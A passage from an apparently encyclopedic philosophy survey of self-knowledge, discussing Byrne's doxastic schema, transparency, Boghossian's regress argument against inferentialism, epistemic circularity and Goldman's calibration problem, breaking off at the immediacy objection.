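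Cassam adds that Moran's own account can lead to alienation. For Moran, a desire is unalienated if it follows the person's view of what she has reason to want. Cassam imagines a different Katherine, who has no children and has always been comfortable with that. She worries that she will regret it one day, and persuades herself that she ought to want a child. If she concludes from this that she does want one, she may be wrong. Even if her reasoning has produced the desire, the desire may feel foreign to her because it doesn't fit her sense of who she is.

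Cassam's reply is convincing about desires, but Matthew Boyle argued in 2015 that it doesn't work for beliefs, even where there is no conflict. Suppose Nora considers the question and says, "Yes, Sacramento is the capital." On Cassam's view, if she then infers that she believes it, she is putting forward a hypothesis about herself that her judgement supports but doesn't guarantee. Boyle finds this strange, because when she goes on to say "I believe that Sacramento is the capital", we expect her to be standing by what she has just said about California. He writes that if all she offered was a well-supported theory of her own beliefs, he would ask to speak to "the believer herself, not just to her biographer".

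Byrne and Paul think that Boyle is a little unfair, because he has the speaker conclude only that she very probably has the belief, whereas Cassam holds that she can know she has it. They also point out that her premise should be that she *judges* Sacramento to be the capital, not that it is. These corrections are fair, but the case is still odd. Cassam has to say that once Nora has judged that Sacramento is the capital, she still has to settle whether she believes it, and she doesn't seem to face any such question. Katherine does face one, which is why she is looking for a hypothesis about herself. To do better with Nora, an inferentialist could have her start from the fact about California instead of a fact about what she judges.

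## Inference from facts about the world

The British philosopher Gareth Evans described how a person can answer a question about his own mind by thinking about the world. In *The Varieties of Reference*, published posthumously in 1982, he wrote that if someone asks him whether he thinks there will be a third world war, he must attend to "precisely the same outward phenomena" as if the question were simply whether there will be one. He would think about governments and armies rather than his own mind. The transparency method is to answer "Do I believe that p?" by considering whether p is true, where p can be any proposition. It is called transparency because a person is supposed to look through her belief, as if through a window, at whatever the belief is about.

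Evans's "must" is too strong. Conlan, Merlo and Wright (2020), in *Eyes Directed Outward*, point out that a person may know at once that she has never thought about a third world war and has no view. They add that in ordinary conversation "Do you think there will be a war?" is usually a question about war, so people naturally answer it by thinking about war. Barnett, in *Inferential Justification and the Transparency of Belief*, compares this to a stranger asking, "Do you know how to get to Washington Square Park?" The stranger wants directions. If she were only curious about how well someone knew the city, he could say yes without thinking about the route. So the way people answer such questions is fairly weak evidence about how they know their own minds. Still, it seems possible to settle what one believes by settling what is true, and several philosophers have based accounts of self-knowledge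 on this, including Moran, whose account does not involve inference.

Evans did not explain how someone gets from a conclusion about war to a conclusion about himself. In his half of Byrne and Boyle, Byrne says that the person infers it, from a single premise:

> p
>
> Therefore, I believe that p.

Byrne takes this pattern from André Gallois, who called it the doxastic schema ("doxastic" means "about belief"). For example, Nora thinks that Sacramento is the capital of California, and infers that she believes it is. Cassam would have her start from evidence about herself, such as what she judges or feels. Byrne has her start from a claim about California, so she still stands by that claim when she says that she believes it.

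### A true conclusion from a false premise

The schema is a bad argument. Its premise does not entail its conclusion, because Sacramento would be the capital even if Nora had never heard of it. The premise doesn't make the conclusion likely either, because Nora has no beliefs about a great many facts.

But Byrne points out that anyone who uses the schema will reach a true conclusion, because inferring something from a premise requires believing the premise. If Nora infers "I believe that p" from p, then she believes that p, so her conclusion is true. Byrne calls the schema "strongly self-verifying". The only exception would be someone who stopped believing the premise just before reaching the conclusion, a case he thinks we can ignore.

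Byrne borrows a case from Gallois to show that the premise of the inference need not be true. Suppose a fortune-teller tells Luis that he will meet a beautiful stranger. He believes her, though he has no good reason to and won't meet one. If Katherine asks whether he believes it, he thinks about his future, judges that he will meet a beautiful stranger, and correctly infers that he believes he will.

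| | Luis believes that p | Luis does not believe that p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p is true | He can use the schema, and his self-ascription is true | He has no premise, so he does not ascribe the belief to himself |
| p is false | He can use the schema, and his self-ascription is true | He has no premise, so he does not ascribe the belief to himself |

The two rows are the same because the result depends only on whether Luis believes that p. In an ordinary inference, the truth of the premise matters a great deal. If Luis wrongly believes that it will rain and infers that a tennis match will be cancelled, he will probably be wrong about the match too.

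Many philosophers hold that nobody can come to know something by reasoning from a falsehood. Suppose Luis has good evidence that his barometer works, though it is broken. He sees that it reads "low" and infers that the air pressure is low. Even if he is right, he doesn't know it. One explanation is that he relied on the false assumption that the barometer works. This would also count against his knowing that he believes in the beautiful stranger, since he inferred that from a falsehood too. Byrne's preferred explanation is that Luis's belief about the pressure is not safe, meaning that it could easily have been false, since a broken barometer might have read "low" on a fine day. His belief that he believes in the beautiful stranger is safe, because if he hadn't believed in her, he would have had nothing to infer it from.

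Byrne admits that safety isn't enough for knowledge. He argues instead that he is describing the method people already use, and that since people do know what they believe, we should assume the method gives them knowledge unless there is a compelling reason to think otherwise. This is reasonable if people do use the schema. But the main evidence that they do is Evans's remark, and Barnett's stranger in the street makes that evidence look weaker.

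### How one schema explains both kinds of access

On Byrne's account, Nora has privileged access to her beliefs because the schema is self-verifying and she has no equally secure way to find out what Luis believes. Her access is also peculiar, because the schema works only for the person who uses it. If she went from "Sacramento is the capital" to "Luis believes that Sacramento is the capital", she would be right, but with less familiar facts the same step would often mislead her about what he believes. She has both kinds of access because a person can use only what she herself believes as a premise.

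The account is also economical, because it requires only the ability to reason and the concept of belief, which Nora needs for other purposes anyway. Byrne supports this by arguing that nobody seems to be self-blind, that is, otherwise rational but able to learn about their own mind only as others do. If self-knowledge came from a separate monitor, we would expect the monitor to fail in somebody while the rest of the mind kept working. Nichols and Stich think this happens in schizophrenia, although their evidence is weak. Byrne adds that if beliefs and desires had separate mechanisms, there should be people who know what they believe in the usual way but have to work out what they want from their behaviour. Katherine is a little like this about having another child, but not about her desires in general.

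In *The Puzzle of Transparency*, Neta doubts that the approach is as general as Byrne hopes. People often answer "*Why* do you think there will be a war?" by considering what indicates that there will be one. But someone might accept that a troop movement indicates war and also think that other evidence outweighs it, so they can't safely infer "I believe that p because of this" from "This indicates that p". Neta's objection doesn't affect the schema for belief, and people may actually make the mistakes this inference would produce. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who praised the quality of identical stockings, seem to have answered a question about themselves by looking at the stockings.

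### From what is desirable to what one wants

Byrne thinks people know their desires in a similar way. To decide whether he wants to stay at home and crochet or go to a concert, he considers the merits of the two evenings. Conlan and colleagues report the rule from his 2018 book: if doing something is a desirable option, believe that you want to do it.

This rule is not self-verifying, as the doxastic schema is. Someone who follows it to infer that she wants to go to the concert must believe that going is desirable, but she can believe that without wanting to go. The rule is therefore reliable only to the extent that people want what they find desirable.

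Suppose Luis is lying on the sofa. He knows that a friend's dinner party would be more enjoyable, but he feels listless and doesn't want to go. The rule seems to lead him to the false conclusion that he wants to go. Byrne answers that further beliefs can block the inference, as happens with many ordinary inferences. Dark grey skies are a reason to expect rain, but not for someone who has just heard a trusted forecaster promise a dry day. Similarly, Luis won't conclude that he wants to go to the party if he believes that he intends to stay on the sofa, that he can't do both, and that staying is neither desirable nor better overall.

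That deals with the simplest version of the case, but a small change brings the problem back. If Luis sees something desirable in staying on the sofa, perhaps because he has a good book there, then the third condition fails and nothing blocks the inference. He would again conclude that he wants to go to the party. The exception also requires him to know what he intends. Byrne has a separate rule for this, on which a person infers "I intend to stay" from "I will stay", provided he doesn't think his prediction rests on evidence. (A student who skipped the lectures may predict that she will fail the exam without intending to fail.)

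Suppose Melissa has given up smoking. She thinks it would be bad to have a cigarette, but she strongly wants one. If she doesn't regard smoking as a desirable option, she has no premise from which to infer that she wants a cigarette, yet she knows that she does. Byrne replies that "the relevant sense of 'desirable' is easy to miss". He might mean that an option is desirable if something about it is attractive, even if it is bad overall. Melissa can see something attractive in a cigarette.

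Conlan and colleagues find this odd, because Melissa easily understands the question whether she wants a cigarette and has no obvious reason to answer it through a question that is easy to misunderstand. The weaker sense of "desirable" also makes Luis's case a bigger problem, since he can see plenty that is attractive about the dinner party. Byrne could avoid this by saying that an option is desirable only if it attracts the person *now*, but then the premise would be about Luis rather than the party. Baker, in *Why Transparency Undermines Economy*, suggests that belief is the easier case because a person's beliefs are her picture of the world. If Nora wants to know what is in that picture, it makes sense to look at the world as she takes it to be. A person's desires aren't part of that picture, which would explain why Katherine can't answer her question in the same way.

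### Whether the inference is reasonable

Many critics think the schema fails even for belief. Boyle (2011), in *Transparent Self-Knowledge*, argues that the inferential approach faces a basic difficulty, and in passages that Barnett quotes, he calls the inference "deeply unreasonable" and even "mad". Suppose Nora asks herself what shows that she believes Sacramento is the capital. "Sacramento is the capital" doesn't answer her question, as she will see on brief reflection. For Boyle, inferring one thing from another involves taking the first to support the second, a general claim that needs separate discussion. Nora can't take the fact about Sacramento to support a claim about her own mind, so she can't reasonably go on believing the conclusion for that reason.

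Gallois tried to show that it would be irrational *not* to use the schema. He imagined a creationist who comes to accept evolution but never ascribes beliefs to himself in this way. Such a person couldn't remember that yesterday he believed that life was six thousand years old. Gallois thought the man would instead have to remember, absurdly, that yesterday life *was* six thousand years old. Byrne replies that the man wouldn't remember that either. He would have changed his mind without noticing, as an animal with no concept of belief presumably does.

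Byrne defends the inference as safe, whether or not it looks reasonable to the person who makes it. That will satisfy many externalists about justification. Neta's description of the view gives internalists a better defence, because anyone who thinks about what inferring is can see that the schema never leads to a false self-ascription. Nora could reassure herself in this way, but she would then be relying on a fact about her own mind, that she has drawn an inference from a premise, as well as on the fact about Sacramento.

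Barnett also rejects the schema, but he doesn't think Boyle's argument refutes it. Boyle's test is whether a person would, on reflection, endorse her premise as a good reason. Any sensible version of that test must allow for people with mistaken theories. For example, a student whose professor has convinced her that she has no good reason to think she has hands may still be justified in thinking so. Byrne can say that Boyle also has a mistaken theory, namely that a good reason for believing something must be evidence that it is true. The dispute is then about that theory, and what Nora would say on reflection won't settle it.

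Byrne could also stop calling the step an inference. Nora's mind would then pass from the belief that p to the belief that she believes it, and she would not need a reason. Conlan and colleagues note that this would leave his explanations of privileged and peculiar access unaffected, but they object that it would require a special mechanism, which Byrne wanted to avoid. Nichols and Stich's monitoring mechanism would suffice, since it has exactly the same input and output as the schema. If Byrne's account is to be a real alternative to Nichols and Stich's, Nora must take the step using her ordinary ability to reason.

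### Suppositions, evidence and confidence

In 2011 Markos Valaris objected that the step doesn't behave like ordinary reasoning. People can draw inferences from things they merely suppose. Luis doesn't know whether it will rain tomorrow, but he can suppose that it will, infer that the tennis match will be cancelled, and conclude that if it rains the match will be cancelled.

Barnett raises the same problem and shows what follows if someone uses the schema in this way. Suppose that the number of stars is even. I can then use the schema to infer that I believe it is even. So if the number of stars is even, I believe that it is. The same reasoning shows that if the number is odd, I believe that it is odd. The number must be one or the other, so I have a true belief about which it is. The same argument works for every other question, so anyone who accepted all these conclusions would have to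 think that he was omniscient.

Byrne had an answer to this in an earlier paper, where he compared the schema to a rule in modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. If a logician has proved p without relying on any assumptions, the rule allows her to conclude that p is necessary. She can't suppose that it is raining and conclude that it is necessarily raining. The doxastic schema could have a similar restriction, so that it applies only to what a person actually believes. Barnett doubts that the logical rule is a good model of reasoning. If a logician is justified in thinking that p is necessary, he suggests, her reason may be that she has proved p, not simply that p.

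Conlan and colleagues object that Luis could obey the restriction only by keeping track of whether he had established that p, which would already require self-knowledge. But he doesn't seem to need self-knowledge for this. When Luis merely supposes that it will rain, he doesn't call off the match, and he doesn't first have to judge that he is only supposing. His mind treats suppositions differently from beliefs, and it could do the same when applying the schema. However, an inference that depends on whether the premise is believed or supposed, and not on how it bears on the conclusion, looks more like a way of detecting beliefs than like reasoning.

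Barnett traces the problem to the general principle that inferring q from p is justified only if p is evidence that q is true. For example, if the forecast makes Luis fairly sure that it will rain, he can also be fairly sure that the match will be cancelled, but not that he *believes* it will rain. Since he is only fairly sure of rain, he presumably knows that he doesn't quite believe it yet.

One of Byrne's further rules for such cases is that if you are in a poor position to tell whether p, you should believe that you don't believe p. Someone who is nowhere near New Delhi, hasn't read an Indian newspaper today and hasn't spoken to anyone there can conclude that she has no belief about whether it is raining in New Delhi. As Conlan and colleagues observe, this rule can lead to mistakes, so people's knowledge of what they don't believe would be less secure than their knowledge of what they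 do believe. They find this implausible, but Byrne welcomes it. In any case, a separate rule for uncertainty doesn't explain why confidence carries over from premise to conclusion in the tennis case but not in the self-ascription.

Byrne's defenders can reject Barnett's principle. A reliabilist may say that an inference is justified if *making* it reliably leads to true beliefs, even if the fact in the premise is no sign of the fact in the conclusion. Almost all inferences are reliable only if the first fact is a sign of the second. Inferring the weather from a barometer, for example, is reliable only if the barometer is connected with the weather. The doxastic schema is an exception, so it can seem unfair to judge it by a principle that fits the other cases.

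Another of Barnett's examples is harder to answer in this way. On Monday Luis believes that it will rain on Tuesday, and infers that the match will be cancelled. If he later changes his mind about the rain, he will also change his mind about the match, because one belief rested on the other. But he will still believe that on Monday he *believed* it would rain. Byrne could say that Luis now remembers what he believed and no longer needs the inference. Normally, though, when someone discovers that his reason for a conclusion was false, he has to find another reason or give up the conclusion, and Luis doesn't seem to have to do either. This suggests that his self-ascription never rested on the claim about rain as his belief about the match did.

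### Discovering a belief or forming one

Nishi Shah and David Velleman raised a different problem in 2005. Suppose Luis has never thought about a third world war. When someone asks whether he believes there will be one, he reviews the news, decides that there will, and says yes. He believes it now, but if the question was about what he believed when he was asked, his answer is wrong. Even if he already had an opinion, thinking about the evidence might change it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, telling him not to draw new conclusions wouldn't help, because he would have to know which conclusions he had already drawn.

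Byrne agrees that investigating a question again is a bad way to find out what one already thinks, but he denies that the schema requires this. He recalls that Obama was born in Hawaii, and from this he knows that he believes it, without weighing the evidence again. Nora can do the same with Sacramento. This answer works well for settled beliefs that come readily to mind. But on a question she may not have considered before, Nora could still mistake a new judgement for an old belief.

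Conlan and colleagues think that some settled beliefs don't fit this answer either. In their example, a mother is convinced that her son is innocent, though someone caught him stealing. She never investigated, so she has no result to recall. She can say "He's innocent" and infer that she believes it, but Conlan and colleagues suspect that she is consulting her fixed opinion and not the facts. Perhaps she is, but this counts more against Evans's picture of looking outward than against the schema, which requires only that she have the premise.

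The case of Luis and his brother raises a more serious difficulty. Luis judges that his brother will repay the loan and infers that he believes this, although he budgets as if he didn't believe it. Byrne's guarantee depends on the claim that a person believes any premise he reasons from. If an occurrent judgement is enough for reasoning, the schema guarantees only that Luis *judges* that his brother will pay, and that judgement may never become a standing belief. Gertler draws a similar distinction, allowing that the transparency method may give people knowledge of their occurrent beliefs but denying that it gives them knowledge of their standing beliefs.

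### Fernández's bypass model

Jordi Fernández agrees that people know their beliefs by attending to the world, but he doesn't think they infer those beliefs from facts about the world. He holds that the same ground can support two beliefs. Suppose Nora looks out of the window and sees snow falling. Her experience leads her to believe that it is snowing, and it can also lead her directly to believe that *she believes* it is snowing. Fernández calls this the bypass model because the second belief isn't based on the first.

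Nora doesn't reason from "It is snowing", so Valaris's objection about suppositions doesn't apply. She also doesn't treat the snow itself as evidence of what she believes. Fernández describes her justification as partly internalist, because she has access to her experience, and partly externalist, because experiences of this kind tend to occur with beliefs of this kind. Her access is peculiar because only she can base a belief directly on her experience.

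But "tend to" is weaker than what Byrne offers. If Nora knows that a film crew is using artificial snow in her street, she may have the same experience without believing that it is snowing. The model works here only if her knowledge about the film crew prevents the self-ascription as well as the belief. Sacramento raises a different problem, because Nora has probably forgotten how she learned that it is the capital. Fernández could say that her ground is now that she seems to remember it, and that this supports both her belief about Sacramento and her belief that she has it.

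Fernández also argues, in response to Boyle's complaint about the schema, that a self-ascription made in this way will seem reasonable to the person who makes it. Nora's experience of falling snow clearly makes it reasonable for her to think that it is snowing, but it is less clear how the experience shows that she *believes* this, unless she also takes for granted that she usually believes what she sees.

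## Two regress arguments

If Nora must assume that she usually believes what she sees, then her knowledge of one belief depends on further knowledge of her own mind, and we can ask how she got that further knowledge. Two arguments turn this question into a regress, in which every answer raises the same question. Boghossian directed his argument at the view that all self-knowledge comes from inference, and he assumed internalism about justification. The other argument, which Boghossian didn't make, challenges externalists, who think that a reliable process is enough. The replies to it are different.

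### Boghossian's regress

Internalists conclude from cases like Sam the clairvoyant's that a person whose belief depends on evidence must grasp how the evidence supports it. Boghossian spells this out in six conditions in *Content and Self-Knowledge*. The table applies them to two inferences adapted from Cassam. In the first, Nora sees droppings on a farm track and infers that there is a pig nearby. In the second, she has just turned down Luis's offer of a pair of socks, and she infers from this that she believes she is wearing socks.

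| | Inferring that there is a pig nearby | Inferring that she believes she is wearing socks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Nora believes that there is a pig nearby | Nora believes that she believes she is wearing socks |
| 2 | She believes that there are droppings on the track | She believes that she turned down a pair of socks |
| 3 | That there are droppings justifies the claim that there is a pig nearby | That she turned down the socks justifies the claim that she believes she is wearing some |
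| 4 | She knows that she believes there are droppings | She knows that she believes she turned down the socks |
| 5 | She knows that believing the second claim justifies believing the first | She knows that believing the second claim justifies believing the first |
| 6 | She holds the first belief because of what she knows in 4 and 5 | She holds the first belief because of what she knows in 4 and 5 |

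The fourth condition leads to the regress. It is easy to overlook in the pig case because philosophers who ask how people know about the external world usually take it for granted that people know what they believe. But in the sock case, we are trying to explain that kind of knowledge. Before Nora can know that she believes she is wearing socks, she must already know that she believes she turned down a pair. If all self-knowledge is inferential, she must have inferred that from something else she believes, perhaps that she remembers shaking her head. She must then already know that she believes *that*, and so on without end. She could never know any of her beliefs, because she would always have to know another one first.

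Boghossian distinguishes this from the more familiar regress of justification, in which each belief needs support from another. He sets that problem aside by not requiring that Nora's belief about turning down the socks be justified. Even if it needed no support, she would still have to know that she had it.

He concludes that "not all knowledge of one's beliefs can be inferential". As the University of Notre Dame notes point out, some of it still could be. Katherine might infer that she wants another child, and Nora might even learn of most of her beliefs by inference, as long as each knows something about her own mind in another way.

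The six conditions create an even bigger problem for Byrne's schema. In that schema, Nora's premise is that she is wearing socks, so the fourth condition requires her to know already that she believes she is wearing socks. Since that is also her conclusion, the result is a one-step circle instead of a regress. Byrne can reject the fourth condition, because his defence of the schema doesn't depend on internalism.

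Internalists might also have reason to reject it. A small child who sees the droppings and infers that there is a pig nearby has to know that there are droppings, but it is much less clear that he has to know that he *believes* there are, since he may not yet have the concept of belief. If knowing the fact is enough, Nora needs to know only that she turned down the socks, and she can know that however people know what they have just done. The Notre Dame notes state a milder requirement, that a person believe, rather than know, that she has the belief she is reasoning from. A child who lacks the concept of belief can't meet that requirement either.

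So Boghossian's argument seems to require a stronger internalism than many internalists need to accept. A weaker requirement, that people must know the facts they consciously reason from, is harder to deny. It doesn't threaten inferences from behaviour, but it matters when the evidence is in the person's own mind.

### Whether promptings need to be known

Cassam replies to Boghossian in *Self-Knowledge and Inference* that the evidence for a self-ascription need not be another belief. Katherine infers from internal promptings that she wants another child, and she doesn't have to know any of her other beliefs first. Cassam sees no reason why people couldn't infer some of their beliefs from promptings too. He adds that this is compatible with two forms of internalism. One requires that the believer have access to what justifies a belief, and the other, often called mentalism, requires that what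 justifies it be part of the believer's mental life. Promptings seem to meet both conditions.

But Katherine can't reason from a feeling she doesn't know she has. Cassam raises this problem himself in *Knowing Your Evidence*. If Nora judges that she is wearing socks and infers from this that she believes it, she has to know that she is making the judgement, or her account of how she knows what she believes is incomplete.

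One might answer that it is enough to *have* the evidence. Someone who sees a pig knows that it is there on the basis of her visual experience, and she can know this without having the concept of visual experience. But Cassam points out that she doesn't infer from her experience that the pig is there. Someone who infers this from droppings does have to know about the droppings, at least if she makes the inference consciously. Katherine's promptings play the same role as the droppings, so the same applies to her.

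This makes the two forms of internalism less helpful to Cassam than he suggests. Mentalists can say that Katherine's feeling justifies her self-ascription merely by occurring in her mind, but then the feeling works as a visual experience does, and she isn't inferring anything from it. The other form requires her to have access to the feeling, and we now have to explain that access.

Inferentialists can give two explanations of how people know their promptings. On the hybrid view, people know their promptings without inference and infer their standing attitudes from them. This stops the regress. Inferentialists who take this view accept Boghossian's conclusion but keep most of what they care about, since they are mainly interested in standing attitudes. The other explanation is that people know their promptings by inference too.

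Cassam objects that the hybrid view explains very little. On that view, Katherine notices a yearning for another child, but noticing something is just a way of knowing it, and she might notice her yearning by inferring it. He also doubts that a yearning for another child has a feel of its own. People can yearn for any number of things, and it would be odd if each yearning felt different. Katherine has memories, images, bodily changes and bits of inner speech, and she needs some effort to see that together they amount to a yearning for a child. She relies partly on knowing that she has recently been wondering whether to have one.

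A defender of the hybrid view could reply that this background knowledge only enables Katherine to recognise her yearning. Nora may need to know that pigs are animals to have the concept of a pig, and so to see that there is a pig in front of her, but she doesn't infer that the pig is there from that knowledge. Cassam answers that Katherine's background knowledge does more than supply a concept, because it is part of her justification. This seems right, because if Katherine found out that for the past month she had mostly been thinking about her sister, who lives abroad, she would have less reason to think that she was yearning for a child.

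Even so, a more modest version of the hybrid view can survive. Katherine may know without inference only that she has a restless, rather sad feeling, or that the words "have another" have just gone through her mind. She then infers what the feeling is about and what the words mean. Cassam allows that knowledge of simple sensations such as pain may involve no interpretation, although he notes that people are sometimes unsure whether to call a sensation a pain until they find out what is causing it.

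The modest version still needs an account of how Katherine knows about the restless feeling. If she doesn't infer that she has it, she must know it in one of Boghossian's two other ways, by observation or on the basis of nothing. These options are probably easier to accept for feelings than for beliefs. Boghossian's main objection to observation was that a thought's content depends on its relations to other things, and a feeling may have no content of this kind. But the words in her mind are a harder case if she has to know that they are hers and that she wasn't remembering what someone else said.

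### Interpretation nearly all the way down

Cassam prefers the alternative view, that people infer most of their promptings too. He agrees that this seems bound to lead to a regress, but offers several replies.

Some of the evidence about one's attitudes is behavioural. A student in Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment who infers that he must have enjoyed the task has to know that he did something dull for very little money, but nobody finds it mysterious that he knows this. Similarly, if someone asks how Katherine knows that having a child has been on her mind for weeks, she can say that she remembers. Cassam thinks that the regress argument gets much of its force from the myth that, to explain one piece of knowledge, we may not assume any other knowledge.

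This is a good answer to a request to explain everything at once, but memory only preserves what Katherine has already learned. When she first found herself thinking about another child, she must have had some way of knowing that she was. If she interpreted that thought by remembering earlier ones, we can ask how she knew she was having those.

Cassam accepts that there is a circle but denies that it is vicious. Katherine interprets her feelings in the light of what she knows about her recent thoughts, and her thoughts in the light of what she knows about her feelings and attitudes. She never has to know that she yearns for a child *in order to* know that she yearns for a child. He compares this to solving simultaneous equations, in which nobody can find one unknown without considering the others. Coherentists, who think that beliefs justify one another by fitting together, give the same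 answer to the ordinary regress.

The equations x + y = 5 and x − y = 1 have one solution because we are given the 5 and the 1. If all we know is that x equals y and y equals x, any number will do. Katherine's interpretations could likewise fit together and still all be wrong. If she mistakes her envy for a desire to have another child, she will probably interpret her memories and daydreams in the same way, and each mistake will seem to confirm the others. To detect such mistakes, she needs some information that doesn't depend on her other interpretations, such as what she did when a friend asked her to look after a baby, or how she felt afterwards.

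Cassam can allow for such information, since he counts behaviour as evidence and claims only that inference accounts for *much* more of our self-knowledge than foundationalists think. But if he does, his view is closer to the modest hybrid view than it first appears, and the remaining disagreement is about how much Katherine can know before she starts interpreting.

Nora's belief that she is wearing socks is a harder case for Cassam because she has so little evidence that she has it. She may have no relevant feelings or daydreams, and if nobody has offered her socks lately, her only evidence may be her judgement that she is wearing some. On one view, to judge that something is true is to believe it. If so, and if Nora can know that she makes the judgement only by knowing that she has the belief, she would need to know her conclusion to know her premise. Cassam agrees that this circle would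 be vicious.

Cassam mentions two ways to avoid the regress. One is to deny that a person always believes what she judges to be true, which Luis's behaviour about his brother's debt gives some support. The other is to deny that knowing about the judgement requires already knowing about the belief. Cassam doesn't choose between them, and he says that Katherine's case shows how one attitude or feeling can be evidence for another. But Katherine's promptings are plainly distinct from the desire she infers from them, while Nora's judgement is much less distinct from her belief. The regress is therefore most troublesome for the ordinary beliefs that people find easiest to know.

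### Whether a reliable process needs checking

Boghossian's regress doesn't affect externalists. Carruthers's mindreading system can use an image without Katherine knowing that she has one, and Nichols and Stich's monitor uses no evidence. But suppose Nora wonders whether her self-ascriptions are reliable. She might try to check them against her beliefs. She says that she believes Sacramento is the capital, so she asks herself whether she does believe it and answers yes, using the same process she is checking. To find out whether the process was right this time, she would have to use it again.

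William Alston made a more general version of this point about self-ascriptions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, he introduced the term "epistemically circular" for arguments that defend the reliability of a source of belief with premises from that same source. He argued that people have no other way to show that their most basic sources of belief are reliable, including introspection, perception, memory and reasoning.

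Suppose Nora writes a self-ascription in her diary every evening and then marks it: "I think I believe that Sacramento is the capital. I do believe that. Correct." After a hundred evenings she has a perfect score and concludes that she is an excellent judge of her own beliefs. Epistemologists call this bootstrapping. Her score is no evidence that she is reliable, because a process that was wrong half the time would have earned the same score if it repeated its mistakes when she marked the entries.

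An externalist can stop the regress by denying that Nora needs to check. A person can know something without knowing that she knows it. If Nora can't show that the process behind her self-ascriptions is reliable, she lacks knowledge about that process, but she can still know that she has the belief.

This reply seems to defeat the regress argument as a refutation. The argument depends on the premise that a reliable source can't give Nora knowledge until she has established that it is reliable, and an externalist has no reason to grant that. Some internalists would insist on something like this premise. Peacocke, for example, objected to inner sense because he thought that self-knowledge involves reasons accessible to the person herself. But he would have to defend that claim without relying on the regress.

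The premise would also prove too much. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if no source can give us knowledge until we know that it is reliable, we face the ancient problem of the criterion and may know nothing. We could avoid this if we knew without inference that our sources were reliable. However, it is hard to see how Nora could know without inference that her self-ascriptions are mostly accurate. That claim is a generalisation about hundreds of cases, and it seems much less obvious than her belief about Sacramento.

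But one problem with the externalist's reply is that it appears to vindicate the diary. If Nora's self-ascriptions are reliable, she knows each evening that she has the belief in question, so she knows that each mark is correct. She then seems to need only simple arithmetic to conclude that she is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia notes that this consequence follows from any theory on which a source can give us knowledge before we know that it is reliable, and that the consequence seems to make knowledge too easy.

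A reliabilist can answer that keeping such a diary is an unreliable method, because it gives a perfect score to good and bad processes alike. This answer seems right, but it depends on how we describe the method. Marking one's own self-ascriptions is unreliable across everyone who might do it, but very reliable among people whose self-ascriptions are accurate, and Nora may be one of them.

The reply also makes self-knowledge depend on introspection being reliable, which may be hard to establish. Michaelian (2009), in *Reliabilism and Privileged Access*, argues that reliabilism implies that people have privileged access to their own thoughts. His argument assumes that introspection is reliable. If it is, Nora may be in an excellent position to know her own thoughts, but the argument gives someone who doubts that assumption no new reason to believe it.

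This is a practical problem for Kate. Her therapist tells her that she distrusts her mother. Suppose it seems to her that she doesn't. If her own process is more reliable than his judgement, she would do better to trust herself, but she can't act on this unless she has some indication that her process is more reliable. Externalism gives the conditions under which Kate knows her own mind, but it doesn't give her a way to work out who is right when she and her therapist disagree.

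### Goldman's problem of calibration

Nora has another way to find out what her standing beliefs are, so comparing her self-ascriptions with those beliefs is not hopeless. She can consider what she has told tourists, and Luis can do the same without relying on her introspection. Behaviour is imperfect evidence, since Nora might have wanted to mislead the tourists, and we learn what people want partly by asking them. But unlike the diary, it can show that she was wrong about what she believed.

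Goldman's "problem of calibration" is to find out how far we can trust introspection. In a 2004 passage quoted in Spener's *Calibrating Introspection* (2015), he divides the problem into two questions, under what conditions introspection works well and for what kinds of mental state. The same two questions apply to a thermometer, which might be accurate only out of the sun and only between −10 and 50 degrees. In *Science, Publicity, and Consciousness*, Goldman (1997) had already rejected the demand that scientists publicly validate a method's reliability before using it as a source of evidence.

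The problem is worst for sensations. A brain scan can indicate that someone is in pain, but only because researchers have matched scans with people's reports of pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this is why Goldman thought we have to use introspection to calibrate introspection, checking whether its results fit with each other and with other evidence. There is no agreement about how to weigh introspective results and other evidence when they conflict.

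Spener proposes to look at what people can do. We explain how a sighted person finds her way home partly by saying that she sees the corner where she has to turn. If her visual experiences were mostly illusions, she might get home once by luck, but she couldn't do it regularly. So it is rational to regard those experiences as accurate when their accuracy helps explain her ability. Spener argues that it is likewise rational to regard a kind of introspective judgement as knowledge when doing so helps explain an ability that relies on introspection.

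Suppose Luis orders his groceries a week in advance by asking himself what he will want to eat, and hardly ever throws anything away. His record is some reason to trust him about what food he likes. The proposal doesn't require him to compare his self-ascriptions with his desires, so it avoids the circle in Nora's diary. It also gives different verdicts for different kinds of state, as a solution to Goldman's problem should. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Spener later distinguishes deliberate attention to one's experiences, passive awareness of them and recollection of past ones. She thinks that each has its own strengths and weaknesses, and that we have to assess their use case by case.

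It isn't always clear that a self-ascription explains the ability. Nora regularly directs tourists to the right city, but her belief that Sacramento is the capital is enough to explain this. She would do just as well if she never thought about her beliefs. A better test would be whether she can tell in advance which questions about California she will have to look up. And Katherine can't use the method to find out whether she wants another child, because people can exercise an ability repeatedly, and she will make this decision only once or twice in her life.

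Sceptics about calibration argue that nobody will be able to detect introspection's errors, because experience is private and introspection is complicated. Andy Mckilliam replied in 2025 that researchers can detect them by repeatedly looking for the best explanation of the evidence. Early thermometer makers were in a similar position, since they had no accurate thermometer to check theirs against. They compared their instruments with each other and with fixed points such as melting ice, and gradually worked out which ones to trust.

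We could use the same approach on beliefs without first assuming that every self-ascription is true. When Luis says he believes his brother will repay him but budgets as if he won't, one explanation is that people are bad judges of what they believe about their families. If that explanation holds up in other cases, we can give less weight to self-ascriptions of beliefs about family and more to others, such as those of beliefs about state capitals.

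## The immediacy objection and the dilemma about implicit inference

Even if inferentialists can stop the regress, people don't seem to infer most of what they know about their own minds. When the tourist asks Nora whether she believes that Sacramento is the capital, she doesn't consult any evidence about herself, and nobody expects her to produce any. In *Content and Self-Knowledge* Boghossian says that in one's own case inference is "neither required nor relevant". He adds that people don't consult evidence about their attitudes even when they have some, and that it normally makes no sense to ask them to defend what they say. The immediacy objection is that ordinary self-knowledge is immediate, so inferentialism is false.

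### The thought about lousy composers

In Boghossian's example, you think, "Even lousy composers sometimes write great arias", and you know at once that you thought it. The view that people learn about their minds only by observing their behaviour wrongly implies that you couldn't know this, because the thought hasn't yet had time to affect anything you do.

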